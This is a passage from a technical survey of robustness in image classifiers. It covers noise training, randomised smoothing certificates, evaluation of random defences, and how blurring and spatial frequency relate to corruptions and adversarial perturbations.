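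In an ImageNet example from Ford and colleagues, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a panda image to be classified as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, where the image was classified as "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were flat, 38% of noisy images would lie beyond it. Ford and colleagues don't report how many noisy images received that label, so the example can't settle whether the half-space picture fails there, but the rate of noise errors for one class is clearly a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any class.

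The relationship therefore seems to hold for networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat at the scale of the noise, and to be weaker for networks trained to resist a particular kind of perturbation. It fits Gaussian noise better than other corruptions, such as fog and low contrast.

### Does the distribution of images make errors unavoidable?

Some researchers have applied the isoperimetric argument to the distribution of natural images. If that distribution were *concentrated*, meaning that most images lie close to any set with a modest probability, a classifier with even a small test error would have errors near almost every image.

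Prescott, Zhang and Evans tested this idea in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They extended the inequality to other norms and to Gaussian distributions with unequal variances. The extended version divides the distance by a norm of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, so a distribution spread widely in some direction can be much less concentrated. They then searched real datasets for a half-space that contains a given share of the images but has few others nearby. An error set of that shape would leave most images safe from small perturbations.

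For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, they estimate that concentration alone would permit a robust accuracy above 93%, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. The most robust model in Bunzel's tally reaches 75.28%, so concentration can't account for most of its errors. But the half-spaces in this search may not match the mistakes a trained classifier would make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic estimate of the limit must account for the labels.

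### Between the average and the worst case

More recent work looks for measures between average and worst-case performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes *probabilistic robustness*, which requires correct predictions for all but a small share of perturbations. It argues that adversarial training is too conservative, while ordinary training leaves networks brittle.

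In high dimensions, a classifier can be right on nearly all noisy copies of an image even when the decision boundary is close to that image. If the boundary is flat, classifying 99% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly at σ = 0.1 requires a distance of only 0.23 from the boundary. Classifying every perturbation of the same length as that noise correctly would require a distance of 5.54. Probabilistic robustness may suit a camera with a noisy sensor, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses the perturbation.

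*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of random noise. The measure treats the network as a black box and takes little computation. Because it describes random perturbations, it has the same limitation.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add noise to a network's internal values and give it the correlations that appear when an attack or a natural change alters the input. This structured noise can significantly improve robustness. Correlations taken from one attack can also help against others, but those taken from one type of natural change transfer poorly to other types.

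## Training with Gaussian noise and averaging over it

The simplest way to make a network less sensitive to noise is to train it on noisy images. Each time an image comes up in training, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise to it and keeps the label. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that, for small noise, this has the same effect as penalising the network's Jacobian.

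### Noise as a Jacobian penalty

Take a network with a single output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared error $\frac12(y - t)^2$. Add noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value independently. If $g$ is the gradient of $y$ and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, then for small noise

$$y(x+\xi) - t \;\approx\; \big(y(x) - t\big) + g \cdot \xi + \tfrac12\, \xi^\top H \xi .$$

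Now square this and average over the noise. Each $\xi_i$ averages to zero, and a product $\xi_i \xi_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ if $i = j$ and to zero otherwise. Up to terms in $\sigma^4$, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(y(x+\xi) - t\big)^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac12 (y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|g\|_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(y - t)\,\text{tr}\,H ,$$

where $\text{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. With several outputs, the squared gradients add up to $\|J\|_F^2$. (Bishop prints the curvature term with half this coefficient, but his formula for cross-entropy has the right one.)

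The curvature term can be negative without limit, but it contains the error $y - t$. A network that minimises squared error returns the average target for each input, so this error averages to zero, although individual errors can stay large when labels are noisy. Noise moves the minimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so the curvature term is negligible there. This leaves a penalty of $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2$ on the whole network, which Gu and Rigazio thought ideal but too demanding to compute. Noise training applies this penalty without computing a Jacobian, which is consistent with their finding that noise gave most of the benefit of their layer-wise substitute.

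The penalty approximates the average error well only when the noise is small, as the toy function $G$ illustrates. At the corner $(1, 1)$, the squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian is 50. If the targets there equal the outputs, the penalty for $\sigma = 0.1$ is 0.25, and the exact average error is 0.252. For $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 25, but the exact average error is almost 49. Bishop's argument also requires a network flexible enough to output the average target, and he derived it for large datasets.

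### Large noise reaches the boundary

For cross-entropy with a sigmoid output $y = s(a)$, Bishop's penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\|\nabla a\|_2^2$. It nearly vanishes when the network is confident, because $y(1-y)$ is then close to zero. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by scaling up the network's scores, as it can in double backpropagation.

Noise closes the loophole if it is large enough to push inputs across the decision boundary. The table shows the earlier two-class example, with a margin of 1, a slope of 1 and the boundary at a distance of 1, now with added noise of $\sigma = 0.5$.

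| | Original scores | Scores × 10 | Scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without noise | 0.31 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| Average loss in noise, from the expansion | 0.34 | 0.0006 | almost 0 |
| Average loss in noise, exact | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so 2.3% of the noisy copies are misclassified in every column. When the scores are 100 times larger, the loss on those copies is large enough to raise the average loss above its original value. The expansion doesn't capture this because it uses only the derivatives at the clean image. Bishop's result therefore describes the effect of mild noise, but the noise levels researchers use against corruptions are often far outside its range.

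### What noise training achieves

Ford and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise and tested each network at the noise level used to train it.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy training images | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on noisy test images | 94.8% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 62.2% |

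At $\sigma = 0.15$, the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, even with newly sampled noise, but misclassifies more than a fifth of the test images. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because noise at this level destroys some detail in such small images. But the 22-point gap between training and test accuracy is also a failure to generalise, and Ford and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness generalises badly too.

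The robustness a network learns from noise can also be narrow. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% in the published version of the same noisy images, which had been JPEG-compressed. The differences between the two versions are hard to see.

Ford and colleagues report that noise training moderately improves robustness to attacks, but they show this only in plots. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) give numerical results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They also tested on ImageNet-C, which contains test images altered by 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

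| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise types | ℓ2 attack of 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training adds ten points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack without lowering accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training adds forty points but lowers clean accuracy by 15. The attack limit of 0.001 is only a quarter of one brightness step and about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255 on ImageNet, so the table does not show that noise training helps at the usual size.

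### Tuned noise and learned noise

The gains on ImageNet-C surprised people because training on noise had hardly helped with other corruptions in several earlier experiments. Ford and colleagues, for instance, had gained only four points on the compressed benchmark. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, left half of each batch clean and tuned $\sigma$. The best value was about 0.5, which is a lot of noise, and a single fixed value did better on the non-noise corruptions than a mixture of levels (47.1% against 45.2%). The two groups also used different architectures, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from tuning.

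Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network trained to raise the classifier's loss. The generator processes each pixel separately, so it can change the distribution of the noise but can't produce spatial patterns, and every sample is rescaled to a fixed length. The median length of noise needed to cause an error in the ordinary network was about 16 for learned noise and 39 for Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator in turns, replayed noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stayed robust to it, and regularly restarted the generator from scratch.

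This is adversarial training against a distribution instead of a perturbation, and the results show how different the two are. The median length of Gaussian noise that causes an error rose from 39 for the ordinary network to 75 with Gaussian training and 137 with learned noise. Yet between the last two, accuracy under attack went up by only about one point. If the decision boundaries were flat, tolerance to noise and distance to the nearest error should grow together. (The comparison is rough, because the median describes noise strong enough to fool the network on half the images, whereas Ford and colleagues looked at noise that causes 1% errors.)

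### Noise in the hidden layers

Training can also add noise to the hidden layers. The same expansion shows that small noise added to the hidden values $h_j$ penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from $h_j$ to the output.

Training can weaken the effect of noise added to a hidden layer by scaling up the values in that layer. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases just before the noise by ten and dividing the weights just after it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the noise ten times smaller relative to the signal and cuts the penalty by a factor of 100. This can't happen with input noise because pixels have a fixed range. Hidden-layer noise therefore needs something else, such as weight decay, to limit the scale of the hidden values.

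### Why random outputs make evaluation unreliable

If the noise stays on after training, the network's answer is random, and its robustness is easy to overestimate. Suppose a network labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of noise draws. A test that runs the network once will probably count the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit the same image twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one error.

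The attack itself is also harder to run properly. Its gradient depends on the noise drawn at that step, so a standard attack may wander about and fail although a good perturbation exists. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, show that even averaging can go wrong. To fool a classifier that averages its probabilities over the noise $\xi$, the attacker should maximise

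$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[F_y(x' + \xi)\big],$$

where $F_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. An earlier attack averaged the losses instead, $\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log F_y(x'+\xi)]$, and was ineffective.

The order of the logarithm and the average can change which perturbation an attack picks. Suppose there are two classes and two noise draws. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, so the averaged classifier is wrong. Another gives it 0.99 and 0.03, which average to 0.51, so the classifier is still right. The average of the losses is 0.92 for the first and 1.76 for the second, so an attack that maximises it would pick the second, which doesn't fool the classifier. Salman and colleagues' objective, which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, is 0.92 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so an attack that maximises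 it would pick the first. They estimated its gradient with up to 128 noise samples per step when testing, and found little benefit from more.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* turns the averaging into a defence with a proof. Start with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often returns when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

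$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it, after Lecuyer and colleagues and then Li and colleagues had proved weaker ones. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The prediction of $g$ can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

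$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof asks how bad the base classifier could be. Suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that it returns class A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. In the worst case, those copies are the ones that become rarest after the move. The ratio of the two noise densities at a point $z$, around $x + \delta$ and around $x$, is

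$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. So the worst $f$ returns A on a half-space, everything up to a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) For a half-space, the calculation is one-dimensional. The boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$, the move uses up $\|\delta\|_2$ of that, and the probability of A after the move is

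$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Any other $f$ gives class A at least this probability. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Class A remains the most probable class as long as its lower bound is larger than the runner-up's upper bound, and solving this inequality for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

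For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and the network returns "cat" on 90% of noisy copies and "dog" on 5%, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.05) \approx -1.64$, so $R \approx 0.25 \times 2.93 \approx 0.73$. In the worst case, a perturbation of that length brings both classes to 43%. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 27.7, which is 38 times the certified radius.

$R$ is the largest radius that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can guarantee, because the half-space classifier's smoothed prediction can change just beyond it. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no prediction and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, $R$ can be much smaller than the distance over which the smoothed prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily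 close to zero.

### A Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on the network

The proof also shows that smoothing produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant. Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$ in noise around $x$. The half-space bound holds for any class, so

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p_c(x+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; \Phi^{-1}\big(p_c(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $x + \delta$ gives the same inequality in the other direction. The transformed score $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ is therefore $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ times the distance moved. Salman and colleagues derive the certificate from this bound. The score of A can fall by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and that of B can rise by at most the same amount, so A stays ahead of B at any distance less than $\sigma/2$ times the initial gap between their scores.

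The transformation allows larger certificates. The plain probability $p_c$ is also Lipschitz, with a constant of about $0.4/\sigma$, but because probabilities cannot exceed 1, its margin certificate with two classes is never more than $1.25\sigma$. With the transformation, $p_A = 0.999$ already gives a certificate of $3.09\sigma$.

The certificate places no conditions on $f$, which can have an infinite Lipschitz constant or be a transformer with ordinary attention, an architecture that the layer-by-layer methods can't certify at useful radii. One can also add the noise at a hidden layer if the layers before it have a known Lipschitz constant $L$. The certified radius at the input is then the radius at that layer divided by $L$.

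The base network's robustness to noise thus translates into robustness to adversarial perturbations for the smoothed classifier. With two classes the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the same half-space formula used earlier to estimate the distance to the nearest error from an error rate. For an ordinary network the formula gives only an estimate, which is good when the boundary is nearly flat, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a proven lower bound whatever the shape of the boundary. The guarantee does not extend to the base network, which may still have an error at a distance of 0.01 from the image. Such errors hardly affect the vote if they fill almost no volume.

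### Counting votes

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. They assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula for the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the cat example, this reduces the radius from 0.73 to 0.64.

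The guarantee is probabilistic. Each image's stated radius has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which could mean about ten false certificates among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, so $R$ can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies the cap would be about $2.5\sigma$, so using a hundred times as many copies raises it by only about half.

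Certifying one image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction alone needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can't change the winner of the ideal vote but can make the vote so close that the program abstains.

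### Certified results

The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for four noise levels and several ℓ2 radii.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
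| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. A radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.25$ requires the network to classify about 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly, which it does for 42% of the images. Voting improves accuracy a good deal. At this noise level the smoothed classifier gets 77% of clean images right, while Ford and colleagues' network got 62.2% of single noisy images right, though the comparison is loose because the architectures differ.

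On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. Their summary table lists the 19% result under $\sigma = 0.5$, but the cap on the radius makes that impossible, and their detailed results give $\sigma = 1$, with a clean accuracy of 44%. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-sized ImageNet images.

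Salman and colleagues improved on this within months. During training, they attacked the smoothed classifier and then trained the base network on noisy copies of the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. With pre-training and extra unlabelled images, certified accuracy at 0.5 reached 63%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

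These results date from 2019, and a base classifier that is more reliable in noise improves them directly. They still compare well with deterministic certificates. LipNeXt, from 2026, certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42 with the help of generated images, a smaller share than Salman and colleagues certified at a larger radius. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% and Cohen and colleagues' classifier 37%. But LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network, while smoothing needs 100,000, and LipNeXt's guarantee doesn't depend on chance. Brau and colleagues consider the computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using smoothing in practice.

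### Smoothing a classifier and blurring an image

Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many sharp copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added. It can be confused with blurring, which also uses a Gaussian average but takes it over neighbouring pixels within one image. Mathematically, randomised smoothing convolves the classifier with a Gaussian in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, while blurring convolves an image with a Gaussian in the two dimensions of the pixel grid.

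The network must classify each noisy copy before the results are averaged. If the copies were averaged first, the noise would cancel and the network would receive the original image. Averaging over noise also differs from blurring the image. For a linear score, the average of $w \cdot (x + \xi)$ over the noise is still $w \cdot x$, whereas blurring generally changes the score. Blurring alone also gives no certificate. It weakens a perturbation made of fine detail, but one that varies slowly across the image passes through almost unchanged, and the network applied after the blur can still be just as steep in that direction.

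## Blurring and spatial frequency

A blurred photograph keeps its large shapes and loses its texture. This can be described more precisely using *spatial frequency*, the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats over a given distance. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. An evening sky that darkens slowly towards the top consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and gravel contain many high ones. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is half a cycle per pixel, where the wave switches between light and dark at every pixel.

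A blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels leaves each wave in place and multiplies its strength by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2},$$

where $f$ is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. With $s = 1$, a wave as long as a CIFAR-10 image is wide (32 pixels) keeps 98% of its strength. A wave 8 pixels long keeps 73%, one 4 pixels long keeps 29%, and the finest keeps about 1%.

### Why a blur alone doesn't make a classifier robust

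All these factors lie between 0 and 1, so a blur never lengthens a perturbation, provided the image wraps around at its edges or is padded with zeros. A blur is therefore a 1-Lipschitz layer, and a certified radius for a network's answer on the blurred image also holds for the original.

But a blur shrinks the differences between classes by the same factors. Suppose two numbers describe an image, the strengths of a coarse pattern and a fine one, and the two classes sit at $(1.5, 2)$ and $(-1.5, -2)$. The best boundary runs halfway between them, 2.5 from each. A blur that erases the fine pattern leaves the classes at 1.5 and −1.5. The attacker now needs a change of only 1.5, all in the coarse pattern, which the blur does not weaken.

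A blur can still help a network that makes poor use of fine detail. For example, two classes might lie at $(1.5, 0.2)$ and $(-1.5, -0.2)$, with a score equal to the coarse strength plus ten times the fine strength. The score at the first class is 3.5 and the weights have length √101 ≈ 10.05, so the boundary is only 0.35 away. If a blur removes the fine pattern, the distance rises to 1.5. The effect of blurring therefore depends on how much of the difference between classes lies in fine detail, and on how steeply the score changes with that detail.

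Both coarse and fine patterns in photographs help identify the class. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. A network classified over 30% of the images correctly when only low frequencies were left, though the pictures looked like globs of colour. Accuracy reached 50% with only high frequencies, although people can hardly see anything in such images.

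### Blurring attacked digits

Before designing the Deep Contractive Network, Gu and Rigazio tried to repair adversarial images by blurring them. They blurred adversarial MNIST images made for their four networks and classified them again. The table gives error rates in percent for two sizes of blur kernel, the window of pixels over which the blur averages.

| Network | No blur: clean | No blur: attacked | Kernel 5: clean | Kernel 5: attacked | Kernel 11: clean | Kernel 11: attacked |
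|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 2.6 | 43.5 | 11.3 | 62.8 |
| N200-200-10 | 1.6 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 47.0 | 14.8 | 65.5 |
| AE400-10 | 2.0 | 99.6 | 3.2 | 68.3 | 16.6 | 78.8 |
| ConvNet | 0.9 | 100 | 1.2 | 53.8 | 4.0 | 43.8 |

The wider kernel helped only the ConvNet. For the other three networks, it caused more errors than it corrected, because it spans more than a third of the width of a 28-pixel digit and the networks had trained on sharp digits.

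Gaussian noise similarly corrected only some of the errors. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the ConvNet's input and hidden layers, and averaging predictions over 20 runs, restored the correct label for more than 35% of the attacked images, with a similarly small loss of accuracy on clean ones. Gu and Rigazio had assumed that errors lie in small pockets, so random noise would move an image out of them. Since most attacked images were still misclassified, they concluded that the regions of error are fairly large. This is consistent with the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues later measured.

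Neither repair brought the error on attacked images close to the error on clean ones, even though the attack had not taken the repair into account. Gu and Rigazio point out that an attacker can compute gradients through a blur, just as through their autoencoders. The attacker can easily get the gradient with respect to the original image by applying the same blur to the gradient with respect to the blurred image. The new perturbation therefore consists mainly of frequencies that the blur preserves. Gu and Rigazio don't report how much distortion such an attack would need.

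### Accuracy on corrupted images

Pictures can also be blurred without an attacker. Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, to compare an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and one trained with Gaussian noise with σ of up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels unless stated otherwise.

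| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of noise | 58.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Four other types of blur | 80.5 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Low contrast, highest severity | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training did better than noise training on every type of blur but worse on every type of noise. However, most of the gain on blur comes from glass blur, which also swaps neighbouring pixels at random and so resembles noise. On the other four types, adversarial training gained less than two points over the ordinary network, and noise training lost almost five. Robustness to Gaussian noise evidently doesn't carry over to blurring in general. A blur changes an image in one fixed direction that depends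 on the image's content, so the geometry of random directions does little to explain its effect.

Both methods did badly on fog and low contrast. Noise training followed the same pattern on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% and on defocus blur from 40.3% to 43.4%, but lowered it on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Much of this loss disappears on the published version of the benchmark, which uses JPEG-compressed images, because compression hurts the ordinary network more than the noise-trained one. At the middle contrast level, the ordinary network scores 53.9% on uncompressed images and the noise-trained network 47.6%. On compressed images they are nearly equal, at 42.0% and 42.4%.

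### An explanation by frequency

Yin and colleagues explain these results by the frequencies each corruption affects. Natural images have most of their strength in low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies. Blur removes high frequencies. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the average, so the change is proportional to the image's own variation and lies mostly in low frequencies. Fog also changes mostly low frequencies. On this account, noise training and adversarial training make a network depend more on low frequencies, which makes it more robust to corruption of fine detail but less robust to corruption of coarse structure.

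To test the idea, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

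They also trained networks with a fixed filter applied to the input images. A low-pass filter keeps only low frequencies, roughly as a blur does, and a high-pass filter keeps only high ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automated search selected for clean accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
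|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Three types of noise | 64.1 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 69.8 | 48.7 | 81.7 |
| Five types of blur | 75.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 88.7 | 64.8 | 86.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |

The low-pass filter gives the best result on blur, since the network never had the detail that blurring removes. On noise it gains less than six points, compared with 25 for noise training. The filter keeps 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, or 22% of the noise's squared length, so the noise that gets through is still 47% as long as before. As the account predicts, the filter hurts on fog and low contrast. (Small differences in such tables mean little. On low contrast, this ordinary network scored ten points below Ford and colleagues', although both have the same architecture.)

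The account fails for fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because the low ones carry most of the image. Another possible reason is that fog and low contrast weaken the image itself, so a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns would ignore some of the evidence.

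AutoAugment avoids most of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the benchmark's corruptions, and a network trained with it still beat the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelation.

### Are adversarial perturbations made of high frequencies?

Gu and Rigazio took the partial success of blurring as evidence that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in high frequencies. Later defences relied on the same idea, using JPEG compression to discard fine detail from the input. Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 only partly supported it. PGD perturbations for the ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they had much more high-frequency content than a photograph. Those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies, as natural images are.

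Even the ordinary network's result does not support filtering as a defence. An attack uses whichever frequencies work best, and if a filter blocks those, others remain. In the single-wave experiment, the ordinary network was vulnerable at almost every frequency. On ImageNet, adding one strong wave cut accuracy to below 10% while people could still recognise the pictures, and this method needs no gradients.

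Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the high-frequency view comes from relying too heavily on CIFAR-10. They split images into 64 frequencies with the transform used in JPEG compression and restricted PGD to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary networks, while low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet, ordinary networks were already most vulnerable to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training did not reverse the trend. The pattern was the same with a different architecture and with an ℓ2 attack. They also repeated the measurement on shrunken images to rule out image size as the cause. One limitation is that their ℓ∞ attack keeps only the signs of the filtered gradient, which spreads some of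 the perturbation into other frequencies.

How much networks rely on low frequencies also varies by dataset. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. This reliance is also why they object to using blurring to study attacks. If removing high frequencies restores some labels, the natural control is to remove low frequencies instead, but that destroys the information about the class along with the perturbation.

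They then trained networks on adversarial perturbations from one part of the spectrum. Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on, including low ones, so low-frequency robustness can be learned despite the failure of fog noise. In ImageNet training, shifting the perturbations towards low frequencies made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. With 90% of the weight on low frequencies, however, robustness fell steeply, because middle frequencies also matter on ImageNet.

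Later work qualifies this account. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on the model's own bias as well as on the dataset, and that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low and high frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure that bias directly by taking the Fourier transform of the network's input gradient, and add a penalty that shifts it. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), adversarial training enlarges margins mainly against high-frequency perturbations and leaves networks weaker against low-frequency ones. Sharma and colleagues had exploited this weakness in 2019 with low-frequency attacks that often succeeded against adversarially trained defences. *Towards a Novel Perspective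 on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the findings as contradictory and the relationship between adversarial examples and frequency as unsettled.

### Filtering inside the network

Convolutional networks shrink their representation of the image several times, usually by keeping every second value. This can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one, an effect called *aliasing*. Zhang (2019) shows in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* how the result can depend on the position of the signal. Max-pooling, which takes the larger value of each pair, turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

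To fix this, Zhang takes the maximum at every position and blurs the result with a small kernel before dropping every second value. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The ℓ2 distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.5.

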